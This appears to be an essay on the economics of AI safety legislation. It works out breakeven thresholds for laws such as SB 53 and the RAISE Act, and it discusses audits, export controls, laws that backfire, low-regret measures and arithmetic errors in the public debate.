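Experts do not agree on which legal measures would prevent a catastrophe. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, describe the measures' effectiveness as uncertain. To find the most promising ones, they ran a Delphi study with 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy. In a Delphi study, experts typically answer several rounds of questionnaires and see one another's answers between rounds. The results can show which measures informed people favor and could help a legislature choose what to try first. They cannot replace data on how well the measures work, because the experts have no record of successes and failures to draw on.

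Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* starts its case for more safety spending with airbags, which add several hundred dollars to the price of a car. At $400 a car and $10 million a life, airbags break even if they save one life for every 25,000 cars over the cars' lifetimes. The government can check that number against crash records, because many thousands of people crash every year in cars of every type. It also runs cars into walls with dummies inside, as the Associated Press notes. The airbag example explains why people pay for small reductions in risk, but it leaves out the difficulty of estimating how much an AI rule would reduce risk.

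Even if society survived AI catastrophes, records of them would accumulate too slowly to show whether a law works. To break even, the $50 million law has to lower the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.95 percent. By the usual statistical standards, an analyst would need about 300,000 years of records to detect a change that small. A law's effect on common incidents would be much easier to detect. If there were 1,000 independent incidents a year and a law cut them by a fifth, the drop of 200 would stand out within a year, since chance alone would usually move the total by only about 30. But an analyst would have to allow for the fact that a law requiring companies to report incidents will raise the recorded number even if the true number falls.

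For rare disasters, an analyst can divide a law's effect into steps and look for evidence on each. Suppose a law requires outside audits of frontier models. The share of disasters it prevents is roughly the share that begin with a flaw an audit could find, times the chance that auditors find it, times the chance that the developer then fixes it.

| Assumption | Hopeful case | Doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
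| Disasters that begin with a flaw an audit could find | 30 percent | 10 percent |
| Auditors find the flaw | 50 percent | 20 percent |
| The developer fixes it in time | 70 percent | 70 percent |
| Share of disasters prevented | 10.5 percent | 1.4 percent |

The $50 million law must prevent 5 percent of disasters to break even, so it does in the hopeful case but not in the doubtful one. Researchers could measure the second row by giving auditors models with planted flaws, as the Coast Guard could have sent impostors to test its card readers. They could measure the third by tracking what developers do after an audit finds a flaw. The first row would remain a judgment, but it would be the only one left to argue over. If auditors found half of the planted flaws and developers fixed 70 percent of the flaws found, the law would break even when at least 14 percent of disasters began with a flaw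 that an audit could find.

A rule requiring developers to publish safety frameworks reduces risk only if readers' objections lead a developer to change its practice, or if having readers keeps the developer from letting its practice slip. A state could compare what developers did before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but it would have trouble attributing any difference to the law, because practices were already changing and nearly every frontier developer sells in California, which leaves no comparison group. A supporter who claims that disclosure prevents a large share of disasters should be able to name cases in which a published framework led a developer to do something it had not planned to do.

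Governments are making some of this evidence harder to obtain. Under the June executive order, the test for which models count as dangerous will be classified, and the director of the National Security Agency will make the final decision. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Secrecy is reasonable here, because publishing the test would show attackers which methods the government can detect. But outside analysts won't know how often the tests find a danger that the developer missed, which is the second step in the chain. The Associated Press also reports that the Commerce Department's testing center has stopped publishing its research. Agencies could publish the number of serious flaws they found and the number that developers fixed, without describing any of the flaws.

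### Laws that fade or backfire

A law that works at first may not keep working. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, finds that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. He argues that preventing harm in the long run depends less on controlling the models than on controlling whatever turns them into harms. A breakeven calculation should therefore not spread the benefit over the law's whole life.

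Suppose the $5 billion law stays in force for ten years but reduces the risk only in the first three, because rivals then catch up. To break even against the $10 trillion disaster, it has to lower the yearly chance by 0.13 to 0.15 percentage points in each of those three years, depending on the discount rate, instead of 0.05. That is about 13 to 15 percent of the baseline. Repealing the law after the third year would restore the original threshold. A legislature could plan for this by setting an expiry date, unless the benefit of giving defenders time to prepare had already covered the cost of the later years.

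A law could also increase the danger. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) formally models how people choose between channels that society can monitor, such as a company's supervised service, and those it cannot, such as a copy of an AI model running on a private computer. Export restrictions, licensing and similar rules change the relative cost of the two. Depending on how users respond, these rules may reduce the uncontrolled spread of AI, leave it unchanged, or speed it up.

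An invented example shows how a rule could backfire. Suppose 100 people a year try to use a monitored service to plan attacks, and the company stops 50 of them. A law then requires strict identity checks, which raise the share the company stops to 70 percent but drive some attackers to unmonitored models, where none are stopped. If 20 leave, the company stops 56 of the remaining 80, and the law helps slightly. If 40 leave, it stops only 42 of the remaining 60, and the law makes matters worse. The law reduces the danger only if fewer than about 29 of the 100 leave, and the threshold is lower once the cost of the identity checks is included. An agency could estimate how many attackers leave by counting the users who abandoned the service when the checks began, though that count would include honest users.

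In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. A law that bound some developers might work in the same way and reduce risk at firms it does not cover. In Shulman and Thornley's race, the least careful developers take the lead, which implies that the same law might increase risk at those firms. The two accounts differ over how rivals react, and until someone observes this, a law's supporters should not assume that it would reduce risk.

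### Choosing laws with low thresholds

Some writers deal with the missing evidence by choosing measures that would cost little even if the danger proved small. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, responds to an open letter in which AI company employees called on governments to pace AI development. Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, partly because governments might regulate badly. They therefore recommend preparations they consider worth making either way, such as giving the government more information about how far companies have automated AI research, and developing technology that lets rival countries verify an agreement.

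One of their five criteria is that a measure should have low costs or clear benefits even if the severe risks prove unlikely. In breakeven terms, its net cost should be close to zero, so that almost any reduction in risk would justify it. Other criteria cover costs that a compliance budget omits. Measures should not slow the spread of existing AI, put more cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that is likely to be misused.

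This approach is a sensible response to uncertainty, but its weakness is that small costs add up. If the baseline risk of a $100 billion disaster were 1 percent a year, a measure costing $20 million a year would have to prevent 2 percent of such disasters to break even. All 23 measures at that price would cost $460 million a year and would have to prevent 46 percent. A government that adopted them one at a time, because each was cheap, would never have to justify the 46 percent figure.

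### Errors in the public debate

People on both sides of the debate over AI laws have published numbers that a breakeven threshold would have improved. Rinehart's estimates for the RAISE Act and other AI bills give total hours and dollars but no threshold. His RAISE figure implies a very low threshold, so leaving it out made the figure look like a stronger argument against the law than it is. Supporters of SB 53 made the reverse mistake when they called its requirements minimal compared with what companies already did. A low-cost law has a low threshold, but it still has to change what companies do to meet it.

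Other numbers come with no reason to believe the spending would work. Jones (2025) writes in the abstract of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* that investing 5 percent of output a year could be justified, "depending on the effectiveness of such investment". Stanford's article omits that condition when it puts the best level of spending at 1 percent or more, although the best level was zero in a third of Jones's simulations. Platypus Economics also uses his framework to argue for much more spending. It discloses that Jones is now on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, a frontier developer, though he wrote both papers before he moved. Opponents of the California and New York bills have not made this mistake in the estimates above, because neither Rinehart nor Encina Advisors calculated a threshold.

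The two most serious numerical errors, in Rinehart's ten-year totals and in Jones's equation, are both tenfold and both involve time. A reader can catch them by restating every figure per year, since a yearly cost must be compared with a yearly reduction in risk.

None of these estimates puts a number on benefits, so none has yet credited the same prevented disaster to several laws. That double counting will become a danger once states publish such numbers, because California, New York and Illinois regulate largely the same companies, and the EU's duties also apply to them. Suppose a developer runs the same tests for California and New York, and New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents adds $2 million a year in costs. New York should justify only the deadline. If the chance of a $100 billion disaster were still close to 1 percent a year with California's law in place, the deadline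 would have to prevent 1 in 500 of those disasters to break even.

The clearest published confusion between absolute and relative risk comes from finance, in Sunstein's claim about cutting the risk of a crisis by one percent. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI, because both forms of the threshold are small percentages. A supporter of the $50 million law might correctly say that it must cut the risk of a $100 billion disaster by 5 percent to break even. A critic who took this to mean 5 percentage points would think the law had to reduce the risk by a hundred times as much, and would reject it as impossible because the baseline risk is only 1 percent. If a supporter instead wrote "0.05 percent" without specifying percentage points, a reader might think the law had to cut the existing risk by only a twentieth of one percent, which is a hundredth of the true threshold.
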